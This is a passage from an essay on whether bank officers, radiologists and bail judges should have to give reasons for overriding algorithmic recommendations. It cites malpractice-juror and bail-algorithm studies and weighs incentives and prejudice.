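These numbers are invented, but they show that the work of writing reasons and the blame are separate problems. Requiring reasons for every decision removes the extra work of disagreeing with the algorithm, but the officer still gets less blame if he agrees. His incentives are the same as if the bank never asked for reasons, so the rule helps only if writing reasons makes him think or gives a reviewer something useful to read.

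Requiring reasons for every decision also takes much more time. If the officer overrides three of his thirty recommendations, explaining the overrides takes him half an hour, while explaining all thirty decisions takes five hours. He would probably start pasting in the same sentence. The bank could instead pick one decision in five at random, after he has made it, and ask for his reasons whether or not he agreed with the algorithm. That would take about an hour and would not penalise disagreement, but most overrides would have no recorded reason.

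Another option is to require reasons for refusals, whatever the algorithm recommended. This ties the extra work to the decision that harms the applicant. Kentucky's rule for drug offences similarly required written reasons for keeping someone in jail and did not mention the risk score. At the bank, however, an officer in a hurry might grant bad loans to avoid the form.

### Doctors who overrule an AI

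Doctors who disagree with an AI may risk much more than ten minutes of writing. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases in which people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

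The AI was right in both cases, so jurors could reasonably think its warning should have made the radiologist look again. But a radiologist has to decide without knowing whether the warning is right. If an AI flags 100 scans and 90 of the warnings are false, the radiologist gets no credit in court for correctly dismissing those 90, because nobody sues over them, but could be sued for dismissing one of the other ten. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans and tests to protect themselves.

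Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Bernstein and his colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk. A written reason for an override might therefore protect a doctor if it shows a careful second look. The sum above leaves out a similar possible benefit to the bank's officer. If the baker later defaulted, a note that he had confirmed her maternity leave would be a better defence than having written nothing.

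Following the AI does not necessarily spread the blame either. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI or the hospitals that adopt it. It also reports that the American Medical Association wants laws that protect doctors when AI products harm patients. Such a law could be fair to a doctor who reasonably relied on a faulty product. But if it did not also protect doctors who overruled the AI in good faith, it would make overruling the AI relatively riskier for them.

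### The case for asking only about overrides

People who defend one-sided rules can accept that such rules discourage overrides, because many overrides are bad. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. Slobogin (2024), who defends risk assessment in sentencing and parole, argues for a presumption in favour of the tools' results. If the bank's officers were like the bail judges, a rule that made them hesitate before overriding would improve the average decision, and the few with good judgement could still override by writing the ten-minute justification.

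Equal treatment is another argument for requiring judges to explain departures. The variation that Stevenson and Doleac found means that two similar defendants could get different decisions depending on which judge answered the phone. Overrides can also reflect prejudice. In slides on the Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for others with the same risk score. A judge who has to give a reason for departing might notice that they don't have a good one.

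That last finding also suggests that Kentucky's requirement was too weak, since the difference appeared even though judges had to give a reason. A prejudiced judge can say "flight risk" as easily as a careful one. A sound override may even take more work than a prejudiced one, because the judge has to find a fact that the score left out. Reasons would restrain prejudice better if each had to include such a fact and if someone compared the reasons across cases. A reviewer at the bank might then notice that an officer excuses employment gaps for men but not for women.

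Angelova and colleagues judged overrides by whether defendants missed court or committed new offences. That is a sensible test of a judge's predictions, but it cannot show whether an override corrected something unfair in the algorithm. An officer who lends to the baker because the score penalises maternity leave might have a good reason for the override even if the officer predicts repayment no better than the algorithm does.

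Because a one-sided rule leaves agreement undocumented, it gives the bank a way to examine its officers' prejudices but not the algorithm's.
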